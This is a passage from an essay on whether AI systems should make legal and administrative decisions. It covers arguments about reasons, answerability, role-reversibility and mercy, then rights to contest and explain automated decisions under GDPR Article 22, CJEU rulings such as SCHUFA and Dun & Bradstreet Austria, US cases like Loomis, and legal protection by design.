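Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, tries to show that no progress in AI can remove the problem. In an imaginary universe, a "syntax monster" predicts every judgment word for word from patterns in earlier texts. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, it can truthfully answer only that certain arrangements of letters tend to follow others. An economist forecasting the market could acceptably give that kind of answer, because a forecast needs no moral or legal basis, but Tom wanted to know why he ought to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes that any AI that works by correlation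 has the same defect, even if nobody can tell its judgments from a human judge's.

This conclusion is too strong. The thought experiment also includes a Martian who predicts judgments from the movements of particles. The Martian could describe a human judge's brain in the same way, but that would not show that the judge had no reasons. The monster lacks reasons because Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that it can only predict. Whether a real system trained on text can learn to use a legal rule is a separate question. Researchers could partly test this by changing one clause of the statute, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the decisions change as the new clause requires. A system that did well on thousands of such tests would not be conforming by coincidence, though Tasioulas could still deny that it was committed to the law.

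Human judges are not always guided by the reasons they give either. In his Chicago lecture, Posner said that how judges publicly justify decisions differs from how they make them, and according to the University of Chicago Law School, he thinks models learn mainly from the "official story". Tasioulas answers that human judges can at least live up to the ideal, so people can reasonably hope that they will. This hope does little to help Ms A if the official deciding her case has already made up his mind and is looking for a paragraph to cite.

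Tasioulas's objection applies mainly to learned systems, such as a model that scores disability claims or proposes a sentence. He allows that older expert systems, whose rules people can state in ordinary language, might overcome the difficulties of explanation. Programs that pay child benefit for each registered child, or issue a fine when a parking ticket expires, have such rules, and the rules actually produce the decisions. Hildebrandt would still ask who had interpreted the statute.

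### Someone who answers for the decision

Even a system that could explain its decisions well would lack what Tasioulas calls answerability. A human judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to the view that it requires this particular decision. She can therefore take responsibility for the decision, and the losing party can hold her responsible for it. Tasioulas thinks this explains why people want their day in court even when they expect to lose.

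The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even if they know the human may make more mistakes. Dhami would prefer the algorithm. Tasioulas takes the offenders' preference as a sign that answerability has value in itself. That may be right, but some of the offenders may simply have hoped a person would be easier to win over.

Tasioulas agrees that people are responsible for an AI system too, but he distinguishes their responsibility from a judge's. A judge answers to a particular defendant for a particular sentence, while the system's designers answer to everyone affected for the system in general, often without having anticipated the result in a given case. In his Chicago lecture, Posner gave a related reason for leaving very close cases to people. If a decision amounts to a coin toss, he wants a person to make it, because others can then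 dispute the choice.

The argument works well for the appellate judges Tasioulas has in mind, who publish reasons under their own names. It is less convincing for a benefits office. The letter ending Ms A's benefit may be unsigned, and the official who wrote it may have moved to another department. Ms A can hold the office responsible, but she could also do that if a program had written the letter. Where an office sends out thousands of decisions each week, its officials may already have so little personal responsibility for them that automation would remove very little.

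For a parking fine or child benefit, it therefore seems enough for someone to answer for the result when a citizen complains. It is reasonable to expect a disability assessor who has met the claimant to defend what she wrote about him. The case for keeping the decision with a person is strongest when a judge sends someone to prison, and the judge should be prepared to tell him why.

Tasioulas thinks this argument applies to current machines and also to the more general AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates, which would be very good at pursuing a goal but would not assess whether the goal was worth pursuing. The argument would need restating for a machine that did assess its goals on moral grounds. Ordinary accuracy tests could not show that a machine had this ability.

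### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to be judged. They want a defence of human judgment that better technology cannot defeat, and they expect the usual one, that people catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin". They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts her neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant and he the juror. The verdict is then something that equal citizens do to one another, and each has a reason to judge as she would want to be judged.

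Tasioulas also values what he calls reciprocity between judge and judged, but he means that both use reason to follow the same law. A machine that could reason about its own commitments might do this without fearing prison. That machine would not satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who require that the judge be able to suffer the same consequences as the person judged.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is only a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. Democracies may need it when judges are human, but be able to achieve the same ends without it when judges are AI. Suppose its purpose is to stop one group from imposing burdens that it will never bear. A machine belongs to no such group, although the people who commission it may. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that being judged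 by an equal is valuable in itself, and no performance test will settle that disagreement.

Judges can also be very unlikely to change places with the people they judge. A judge who is a citizen will not be deported, and one with a large pension is unlikely to apply for housing benefit. If the reversal has to be realistic, the argument excludes many human judges as well. If a mere possibility is enough, it is hard to see why it would make them more careful.

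Taken literally, the role-reversibility argument fits the parking fine best, since the official who issues it probably drives and could be fined too. Yet few people would insist on a human decision for that reason. Something else must explain why role-reversibility matters for a prison sentence and not for a fine, presumably the severity of the consequences or the condemnation that a criminal verdict expresses. A disability assessment falls in between, because any assessor could become disabled. The child benefit involves hardly any judgment for which the parties could exchange roles.

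### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, connect this idea with mercy. They argue that a judge who could be in the defendant's place is more able to show mercy, which is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UConn School of Law's account of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the more cautious claim that mercy is "far harder" to automate than justice. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

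Suppose a program took two years off the sentence of every offender who met five conditions. Anyone who met them could demand the reduction, so it would no longer be undeserved. The claim that a program cannot show mercy is therefore plausible, but only if mercy must be undeserved. Tasioulas thinks legal rules can be merciful too, as when sentencing guidelines allow leniency for repentance. A program could apply such a guideline if it could tell whether the repentance was sincere, which judges also find difficult.

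Much of what people call mercy may be a correction of harsh law. *Mercy in Context* gives the hypothetical example of a murderer whom the law requires a judge to imprison for fifty years. Her lawyer asks for a shorter sentence because she won a medal in the army. Defenders of mercy say that a judge who refused to listen would be ignoring a morally relevant fact. But if her service is relevant to the right sentence, considering it is equity, which means doing justice in an unusual case. *Mercy* describes a drug offender named Jones, whose sentence President Obama cut in 2015 to the 16 years she had already served. Obama's reason for such decisions was that "the punishment didn't fit the crime", which is also a reason of justice.

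Mercy in the strict sense is leniency that the offender has no claim to, and it is hard to reconcile with the rule of law. The legal scholar Dan Markel argued that it gives offenders less punishment than they deserve, treats people who committed the same crime unequally, and sets aside what the voters' representatives decided. An observer may also be unable to tell a judge's mercy from favouritism. Better machines would weaken the argument from mercy less than the other arguments for keeping decisions with people, but anyone who relies on it has to accept some of the arbitrariness that the rule of law is supposed to prevent. Many countries limit the problem by giving the power of pardon to a head of state rather than to every official.

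The argument from mercy applies to prison sentences, and above all to pardons. It is a weak reason to employ more traffic wardens, even though a warden who tears up a ticket may be merciful. It also doesn't extend to disability or child benefits, because claimants are asking for what the law owes them and could fairly resent receiving it as a kindness.

### The people who are waiting

Protecting any of these values means giving something up. Tasioulas cites OECD research that found only 46 per cent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law. He does not claim that answerability outweighs every gain in speed or accuracy, and he wants people to judge each proposed use separately.

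Suppose an office receives 12,000 disability claims a year and its officials can decide 10,000 of them properly. After three years, 6,000 people are waiting, and a new claimant waits about seven months. The officials may be conscientious, listen to each claimant and give reasons, but the next claimant may be borrowing money for food. If a program could approve the 5,000 clearest claims each year at once, the officials would have 7,000 left to decide and could clear the backlog in two years.

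In this arrangement the program only grants claims, and a person decides every case that might end in refusal. Most of the arguments for human judgment are much weaker when a claimant gets what she asked for. Mr B, for example, is unlikely to complain that nobody was answerable for approving his claim. The office must still check the approvals, because a claimant who was paid by mistake may later have to repay money she has already spent.

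Many disputes cannot be divided in this way. If two separated parents both claim the child benefit, or both want the child to live with them, quickly granting one parent's request means refusing the other's. Courts regularly handle such disputes, and the stakes vary widely. One participant in a discussion reported by Village Magazine could accept a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but not for sending someone to prison or taking children into care. The car's buyer may lose something if no person hears her case, but she may lose more if the hearing is two years away or would cost more than the £500.

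## What a person needs in order to contest an automated decision

Any way of deciding benefit claims produces some mistakes. All the writers discussed so far want them corrected, but they disagree about who should find them. Huq wants reviewers to examine how the whole system performs, and Coglianese wants the agency to show by testing that its model works. Hildebrandt and Bayamlıoğlu also want Ms A to be able to dispute the decision herself, so they have to consider what she would need to know.

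### Explanation and justification

Suppose the housing office answers Ms A's complaint with a full and honest account of her fraud score. The average claimant scores 0.30. Her four house moves added 0.25, a gap in her employment record added 0.18 and her age added 0.09, for a total of 0.82. This explains how the system reached its output, but it does not justify stopping her benefit. To justify that, the office would have to give her the reason the law permits or requires it. The statute permits it only if she lives with a partner she has not declared, and nothing in the account concerns a partner.

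The account may be completely accurate and the decision still unlawful. If the office also sent her the source code and all the old files, she could follow the calculation more closely, but she would not find a step connecting her house moves to the statute.

An office can also have a justification without giving an explanation. An official might visit Ms A because of her score, find a man living there who admits he is her partner, and stop the benefit for that reason. The decision would be lawful even if the letter did not mention the score. But if the model gave higher scores to people with foreign surnames, the office discriminated in choosing whom to visit, and she could complain about this only if she knew how the score worked. An explanation is therefore useful to her as evidence, even though it cannot justify the decision.

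Hildebrandt draws the same distinction within data protection law, as Bayamlıoğlu (2021) reports in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*. An organisation that uses personal data must state its purpose, and Hildebrandt separates this purpose from the task that the designers give the algorithm. The office's purpose is to pay housing benefit to people who are entitled to it, while the algorithm's task is to reproduce the labels on old files. Explaining how the algorithm performs its task does not show that the office is pursuing a lawful purpose in a lawful way.

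### What keeps Ms A from answering

Bayamlıoğlu treats opacity, weak causation and biased processes as sources of unequal information between an organisation and the person it decides about. A model may be opaque because it contains so many interdependent rules that nobody can follow them, or because it relies on patterns that make no intuitive sense even to someone who can see them. Some systems also keep changing their rule as new data arrive, so if Ms A complains in June, the rule that stopped her payment in March may no longer exist unless the office kept a copy.

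Organisations also keep systems opaque on purpose. The office may fear that claimants will game the score, and the company that built the model may fear that rivals will copy it. Bayamlıoğlu argues that the fear of gaming does not justify secrecy in every case, because people game systems in different ways. A borrower who starts paying her bills on time to improve her credit score is doing what the lender wants. Another borrower may discover which superficial features the model uses and imitate them without becoming more likely to repay. Only the imitation makes the score less accurate, and people can imitate only features they can change. The office might therefore have a reason to hide how it treats reported moves, but it would have little reason to hide how it treats Ms A's age.

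A person has nothing to refute when a decision rests on facts that have only a weak causal link to what is being decided. A woman who has moved four times cannot deny it, even though her moves do not show who lives in her flat.

Bias is hard to contest because it cannot be seen in one person's file. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, of whom 20 commit fraud. Officials have checked 80 per cent of the claimants in the first district and 20 per cent in the second, so they have found about 16 cases in the first and 4 in the second. A model that counts everyone else as honest will rate the first district as four times as risky as the second. Ms A may learn that her postcode raised her score, but she would need figures about other people to discover that the difference comes from how many claimants officials checked in each district.

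### Four disclosures and the challenges they allow

Bayamlıoğlu proposes reconstructing a decision as the application of norms to facts. To do this, people would need the organisation to disclose the input data, the norms in the system, the context and consequences of the decision, and the people and bodies responsible.

If Ms A has the *input data*, she can correct mistakes. For example, the register may have recorded a move when the council only renumbered her building, so she has moved three times, not four. She can also ask whether the training data represented people like her. If the old files came from a city where most tenants have long leases, and landlords in her town rarely let a flat for more than a year, four moves mean something different for her. This disclosure works best when people have chosen the features. As Bayamlıoğlu admits, a deep neural network can construct its own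 features from raw data, and there may then be no meaningful list of features to give her.

If Ms A knows the *norms*, she can make two challenges. She can dispute the norm behind the inference by arguing that frequent moves are an unreliable or irrelevant sign of fraud. She can also accept that her score is accurate as a statistic but deny that 0.80 entitles the office to stop her payment. The second is probably her best argument, because she only has to compare the office's condition with the one in the statute.

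The *context and consequences* include where the decision ends, who else receives the result and what they may do with it. A credit score can affect whether an applicant gets a loan, how large it is and what it costs. If the housing office passes Ms A's score to the tax authority or keeps it for five years, she can object that the office is using her data for an undeclared purpose. She can also argue that stopping the whole payment was disproportionate when the office could have sent somebody to visit. Bayamlıoğlu thinks people need to know both why the organisation made its decision and why it did not make a different one.

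If she knows who the *responsible actors* are, she can direct her complaint to the right one. She can raise a wrong address with the register, a badly labelled old file with the fraud department, and the threshold with whoever chose it. Knowing who is responsible may also give her a new argument. If a private contractor set the threshold, she can ask whether the law allowed the office to leave that choice to a company, and whether the contractor earns more when the system flags more people.

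Bayamlıoğlu turns these disclosures into questions that an organisation should be able to answer. They cover the training data, whether the organisation can give legally, ethically and socially acceptable reasons for the consequences, whether it uses the results for the declared purposes, and whether people know how to contest a decision and who is liable if they learn too little. Drawing on Hildebrandt, Bayamlıoğlu suggests that decisions may be unlawful simply because those responsible cannot answer these questions. The demand for acceptable reasons matters most because it requires a justification, which a list of weights does not provide.

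Most people could not study all of this in the weeks before their rent is due, but some of the most useful information is easy to provide. The office could state in a few lines that it stops payments at 0.80, who chose that number and which company built the model. A tenants' adviser could begin a legal challenge with that alone. The inference norms are much harder to set out, and only some challenges depend on them.

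### Article 22 of the GDPR

In the European Union, the right to contest an automated decision comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation may not base the decision on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless further conditions are met.

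Each exception requires safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must itself provide suitable safeguards. Ms A has no contract with the housing office and never agreed to the scoring, so if software alone stopped her benefit, the office would need a law that authorises automated decisions. Without one, it would breach Article 22 even if she did have an undeclared partner.

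Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and many have argued that organisations can avoid it by involving a person nominally. An earlier version of the provision appeared in the EU's 1995 data protection directive and originated in a French law of 1978. According to Bayamlıoğlu, regulators and courts mostly overlooked it. In more than twenty years, no case before the European courts tested the directive's right of access to the logic of automated decisions.

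Bayamlıoğlu reads the present article as a guarantee of fair procedure, with the right to contest at its centre. On this reading, the organisation must do more than receive an objection. It must hear the merits of the appeal and justify the result. He explains this with a distinction from continental contract law. Duties to inform people resemble a doctor's obligation of conduct, which is usually to treat a patient carefully, not to guarantee a cure. The right to contest resembles the obligation of result that a carrier takes on by promising to deliver a parcel. An office that informs people very well has therefore still failed if Ms A cannot get her objections heard and decided. It must then make its decisions contestable or stop automating them.

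The grounds for challenging a decision must come from the relevant field of law, such as labour, consumer or insurance law. The article does not settle whether Ms A's objections are valid, so she needs the GDPR to find out how the office decided and the housing statute to show that it decided wrongly.

Bayamlıoğlu divides the measures that could make decisions contestable into two layers. The first is information that people can understand themselves. The GDPR already requires organisations to disclose their purposes and legal basis and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The second is for cases where complexity or legitimate secrecy makes such information insufficient. It includes designing simpler models, logging each decision, letting a trusted institution inspect secret material on people's behalf, and testing the system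 with other software. A tester might change each of Ms A's features in turn, holding the rest constant, and observe the score. Such tests can show which features mattered in her case but may be misleading about other people's.

He then suggests four ways to regulate a system, depending on its risks:

- **A ban:** the law forbids fully automated decisions if people cannot contest them properly and the benefits do not justify the risks.
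- **Design and procedural requirements:** the organisation must meet these before it uses the system, often combined with tests afterwards.
- **Tests of outputs only:** the law accepts a system that nobody can constrain or open up, provided that it passes tests for such things as discrimination.
- **Information only:** the ordinary duties to inform people are enough.

The third option fits badly with the obligation of result, since Bayamlıoğlu concedes that it may not allow a full contest. He suggests compensating for this by suspending a decision once the person challenges it, or by making the organisation prove its case. Either would help Ms A more than most explanations. If a challenge suspended the decision, she could pay her rent while she contested it, and the office would have a reason to answer quickly.

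### The dispute over a right to an explanation

Article 22 does not mention an explanation. In 2017, Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR therefore gives people no right to have an individual decision explained after the organisation has made it. Recital 71, in the law's preamble, does mention "an explanation of the decision", but recitals only help readers interpret an EU law and do not create rights by themselves. Wachter and colleagues noted that the legislature had listed the other safeguards in the binding article and left this one out.

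Bayamlıoğlu replied that the dispute mostly didn't matter, because nobody can contest a decision without learning the reasons for it, and so a right to contest already includes whatever explanation the contest requires. He thought the legislature may have omitted the phrase to leave room for other methods too. He cites Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who warned that critics who treat explanation as an end in itself "risk demanding the wrong thing". His argument is persuasive about the law's purpose, but the wording supported Wachter and colleagues, and the question remained open until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on it.

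### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU first had to determine what counts as an automated decision. The case is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores were at issue. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

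If that were right, OQ could not have obtained the reasons from anyone. SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, claimed not to have decided anything, and the bank that made the decision generally would not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU avoided this result by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person affected invokes it.

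An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score can be a decision, and noted how much the ruling depended on the German court's description of what banks do. If Ms A's office bought its scores from a company and followed them almost every time, the company's scoring would fall under Article 22. If officials investigated every flag and rejected half of them, it probably would not. Ms A would need to know how the office uses the scores to tell whether Article 22 covers them.

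Bayamlıoğlu had worried that people might have weaker protection when a law authorises the decision, because Article 22 lists the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision only for cases based on contract or consent. Some member states had already given public bodies something close to a blanket exemption. In the same ruling, the CJEU held that an authorising law must provide at least these three rights. A parliament may therefore let the housing office automate its decisions, but it may not take away Ms A's right to contest the result.

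### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the explanation itself. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

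An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received meaningful information. When the city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, she sued again, and the new court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check its answers.

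The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. It based this right on Article 15, which gives people access to meaningful information about the logic involved, and read that article in the light of Recital 71 and the right to contest. The right therefore exists, although Wachter and colleagues were right that Article 22 does not contain the words. The blog post *Right to explanation* notes that the court also describes the safeguards in Article 22 as rights that individuals hold, not just duties of the organisation.

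The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this even if the system is complicated. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For Ms A, the office might state that with two house moves instead of four, her score would have been 0.70 and the payment would have continued.

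She can understand a short sentence like that, but it explains the decision without justifying it, and it might even mislead her into thinking that she should have moved less often. It is useful mainly because it reveals the condition the office applied, which she can then challenge under the statute. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, considers explainable AI (techniques that make a system's outputs understandable) essential for meeting the article's transparency duties. Such techniques could produce the sentence about house moves, but not a legal reason for counting the moves.

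### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion. An organisation that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when the information includes other people's data, such as the scores CK would have needed for comparison.

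This stops an agency from judging its own claim to secrecy, but the person may still have to argue against something that only the judge has read. The same problem has arisen in EU immigration cases. In Hungary, courts can read classified files about foreigners whom the security services consider dangerous, but neither the foreigners nor the immigration office learn the reasons. Matevžič (2026) objects in *Bukla (C-26/25)* that a judge's access does not enable the person to answer the allegations. The CJEU ruled in a 2013 case about free movement that authorities must always tell the person the essence of the grounds, even when state security is at stake. It would be strange to give a credit agency's formula more protection than state security.

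German courts have been slow to apply the European rulings. In September 2026, Janal, in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, criticised the civil courts for largely keeping their old position and finding new arguments for it. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in four cases in which people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA formally won all four appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden. But according to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the judges rejected its general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score really determined whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighted those ratings.

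The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. Dresden must now examine each score separately, and the claimants must reword two requests that the judges found too vague. Rijo adds that the court questioned whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", since the agency calculates it only for consumers themselves. Excluding it would make sense legally, because lenders never receive the base score and so can't refuse a loan because of it. But consumers may then have no right to an explanation of the score they are most likely to know about.

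### Loomis and the Houston teachers

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so people have relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to use fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property. Two well-known cases about secret formulas had opposite results.

In Wisconsin, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, rated him high risk, and the judge referred to this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not test the score because the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that the score came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, which he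 could check, and that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence. The court required that judges in future receive written warnings about the program's limits, and it ruled that a score could not be the determining factor in a sentence.

The Houston school district judged teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved, using a formula owned by the software company SAS. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed its claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could have led to a dismissal without anyone noticing the error. The district was also unwilling to correct single errors promptly, since recalculating one teacher's score could change everybody else's. The case was settled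 that year before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

The courts disagreed about what a person must be able to check. The Wisconsin court thought it was enough that Loomis could see his answers and his score, though not the norms that connected them. The Houston judge thought access to the data was not enough if nobody outside the company could verify the calculation. The courts may have differed partly because the scores carried different weight. Loomis's judge gave other reasons for the sentence, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job mainly because of her score. But the Wisconsin court's distinction is hard for an outsider to apply, because nobody can measure how much a score influenced a judge who also gave other reasons.

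The Houston judge took a simpler view of trade secrets than the CJEU later did. The company could keep its formula secret, but a public authority should stop using the formula if the secrecy prevents it from giving people a fair procedure. This works well for governments, which can choose other suppliers or methods, but it is less useful against a private credit agency, whose business depends on its formula.

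Even the Houston teachers won only part of what Bayamlıoğlu would have wanted for them. They could demand to check that their scores had been calculated correctly, but they could not demand a better reason for judging teachers by test results. The judge rejected their separate argument that the scores were too unreliable a basis for such decisions, because the constitution required only a rational connection between the method and the district's aims.

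### Rights that few people use

All these rights depend on people using them, and few do. The old European provision was hardly used for two decades. Those who go to court may wait years for a result. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. CK won her first case in 2019 and was still trying to enforce the ruling in 2025, over a contract worth €10 a month. Hardly anyone would litigate for that long over such a small sum. A low number of complaints is also no evidence that a system works well, since people who do not know about a score cannot complain about it.

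The fraud model in the earlier example flagged 490 honest households. If the office stopped all their payments and one household in ten complained, 441 would not get their money back even if every complaint succeeded. Huq's preference for examining whole systems therefore seems sensible. But how many people a successful challenge helps depends on which of the four disclosures it uses. Ms A would help only herself by correcting the number of her house moves, but if she persuaded a court that the statute does not allow the office to stop a benefit because of a score, the ruling should protect all 490 households.

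People can also complain together. In France, 171 Uber drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, that the company had automatically blocked their accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch data protection authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), the authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed the fine.

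None of the drivers had to understand the software or pay for years of litigation, and the change should benefit many who never complained. Article 22 prohibits such decisions whether or not anyone invokes it, so an authority could even act without a complaint. But the events took place between 2018 and 2022, and the authority's decision became public only in October 2026. A fine also does not replace the income drivers lost while they could not work. To recover it, each driver would have to claim compensation, which is another individual right.

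## Can legal protection be built into the software?

The Uber drivers could complain only after the company had blocked their accounts, and Ms A can appeal only after her rent money has stopped. Safeguards in the software might protect people sooner. For instance, a program could continue a payment until an official enters a statutory ground for stopping it. Lawyers and engineers have proposed many such designs, but they disagree about the aim. Some want software that makes compliance with the law automatic, while Hildebrandt wants software that lets people challenge it.

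### Legal by design and legal protection by design

Hildebrandt takes the phrase "legal by design" from a 2015 article on banking regulation by Lippe, Katz and Jackson. They thought the law was growing too complex for banks to manage with human experts alone, and proposed splitting the work on a bank's contracts into small tasks for many lawyers. Each contract would then be converted into a data object that the bank's computers could query, for example to estimate its risks under different scenarios. Hildebrandt uses the phrase more broadly to mean translating legal norms into code so that compliance becomes wholly or partly automatic. The program that stops a benefit when the register shows two adults is an example.

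Hildebrandt asks how anyone could check that the banking scheme's code captures the rules if they are too complicated for a human auditor. The scheme also treats regulation as a burden on banks and leaves out its purpose, which includes protecting people whose lives a financial crisis would disrupt. In *Legal Protection by Design*, Hildebrandt also argues, as does Brownsword, that a norm nobody can disobey is discipline or administration, not law. She therefore calls "legal by design" an oxymoron.

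Under Hildebrandt's alternative, legal protection by design, designers ask how a system will affect people's rights, then change the design so that it does not weaken them. At a minimum, she argues, people must be able to appeal against an automated decision and obtain a meaningful explanation of its logic. Whoever uses the system must give them a legal justification, and an independent court must hear any claim that these rights were violated. She also wants the people who will bear the consequences to take part in the design. She does not expect one set of safeguards to suit every purpose, so a benefits office would need different ones from a hospital.

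In Ms A's case, the software could require an official to enter the statutory ground for stopping the benefit and the evidence that she has a partner. It could then send her both, along with the register entry and the address of the office that can correct it. It could also store the version of the rule it applied and keep paying her while she appealed. Hildebrandt also wants outsiders to be able to test such systems, and suggests that the law might require open-source code to allow this.

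However, this design also contains rules that nobody can disobey. An official cannot stop the payment without giving a ground. If unbreakable rules are not law, this safeguard is not law either, so the oxymoron does not separate the two approaches well. A better way to distinguish them is by whom the code constrains and what people can still dispute afterwards. The two-adult program settles whether Ms A has a partner, whereas the compulsory field makes the office state a ground that she can dispute. Designers can still get a safeguard wrong, for instance by giving officials a menu of grounds that omits the true one, so a court must be able to review the safeguard too.

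Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, contrasts Hildebrandt's approach with ethics by design, in which developers try to build values such as fairness and transparency into a system. European Commission guidance sets out 63 tasks for these developers, but following ethical norms is voluntary. If protecting privacy makes a model less fair to a minority, nobody has the authority under ethics by design to decide which value should give way, whereas law has courts and regulators to settle such conflicts. Moraes adds that a design cannot enforce itself and only makes the surrounding law easier to enforce.

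Moraes's main example is the cookie banner, the notice that asks website visitors to accept tracking. It builds a requirement of data protection law into the design of the page. But researchers have documented that some website owners design their banners to trick visitors into accepting more cookies than they need. A housing office could similarly offer an appeal button but place it at the end of a twelve-page form. Moraes concludes that code will always need outside oversight. This is sensible, but it also means that design can replace fewer of the existing legal safeguards than one might hope.

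### Rival framings of the same person

Hildebrandt's idea of agonistic machine learning is more specific to learned models. She introduced it in connection with what she calls the incomputable self. Computers can calculate a great deal about a person, but in different ways, none of them final. Developers choose which facts to record, what the model should predict and how to measure its success, and each choice frames the person differently. Hildebrandt sees a danger that one framing will come to determine how institutions treat someone. She wants to acknowledge computation's limits and its "framing problem" rather than reject computation.

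"Agonistic" comes from the Greek word for a contest. Agonistic machine learning would require developers and users to expose a system to competing framings of the same problem, including those of the people the system affects.

Suppose the office's fraud model was trained on 1,000 files that officials had closed as fraud. A tenants' group reads the files and finds that only 300 record an undeclared partner. In 500 the claimant had filled in a form wrongly, and in the other 200 the claimant had missed an appointment. The model has therefore been trained to flag people who struggle with paperwork as well as people who cheat. The group could ask for a second model, trained to predict only undeclared partners. It could also ask for one that predicts which claimants receive less than the statute grants them, since the office has a duty to avoid underpaying people as well as overpaying them.

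A rival model can be useful even if it is no more accurate. Suppose that both fraud models flag 650 of 10,000 claimants, and that each list contains 160 people with an undeclared partner. But only 400 households appear on both lists:

| | Households | With an undeclared partner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both models | 400 | 130 | 32.5% |
| Flagged by only one model | 500 | 60 | 12% |

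An office with only one of the models would flag 250 of those 500 households without knowing that an equally accurate model would not have flagged them. If Ms A is one of them, she can argue that being flagged depended heavily on which model the office chose. The office could reply that 12 per cent is still six times the rate among all claimants. That rate may justify a visit, but it hardly justifies stopping her rent money.

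Hildebrandt mentions a related idea for software that predicts court judgments. The software could run several algorithms that reach different outcomes from the same training data, so that lawyers would see more than one reading of a case.

Publishing error rates by group could also expose a framing. If the model wrongly flags 490 of 9,800 honest claimants, its error rate is 5 per cent. But if 2,450 of those claimants have moved house at least three times, and 294 of the mistakes concern them, the rate is 12 per cent for people like Ms A and under 3 per cent for everyone else. An even simpler measure is a box in which she can write that the second adult is her brother. This would help only if the system paused the decision until somebody had read what she wrote.

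These measures have limits. Two models trained on the same files can make the same mistake, for example if officials checked one district much more often than another. The office could deliberately choose a weak rival model, and a tenants' group may be unable to pay a statistician. More framings also give people more to argue about without settling the dispute, so Hildebrandt's theory still needs a court to decide it.

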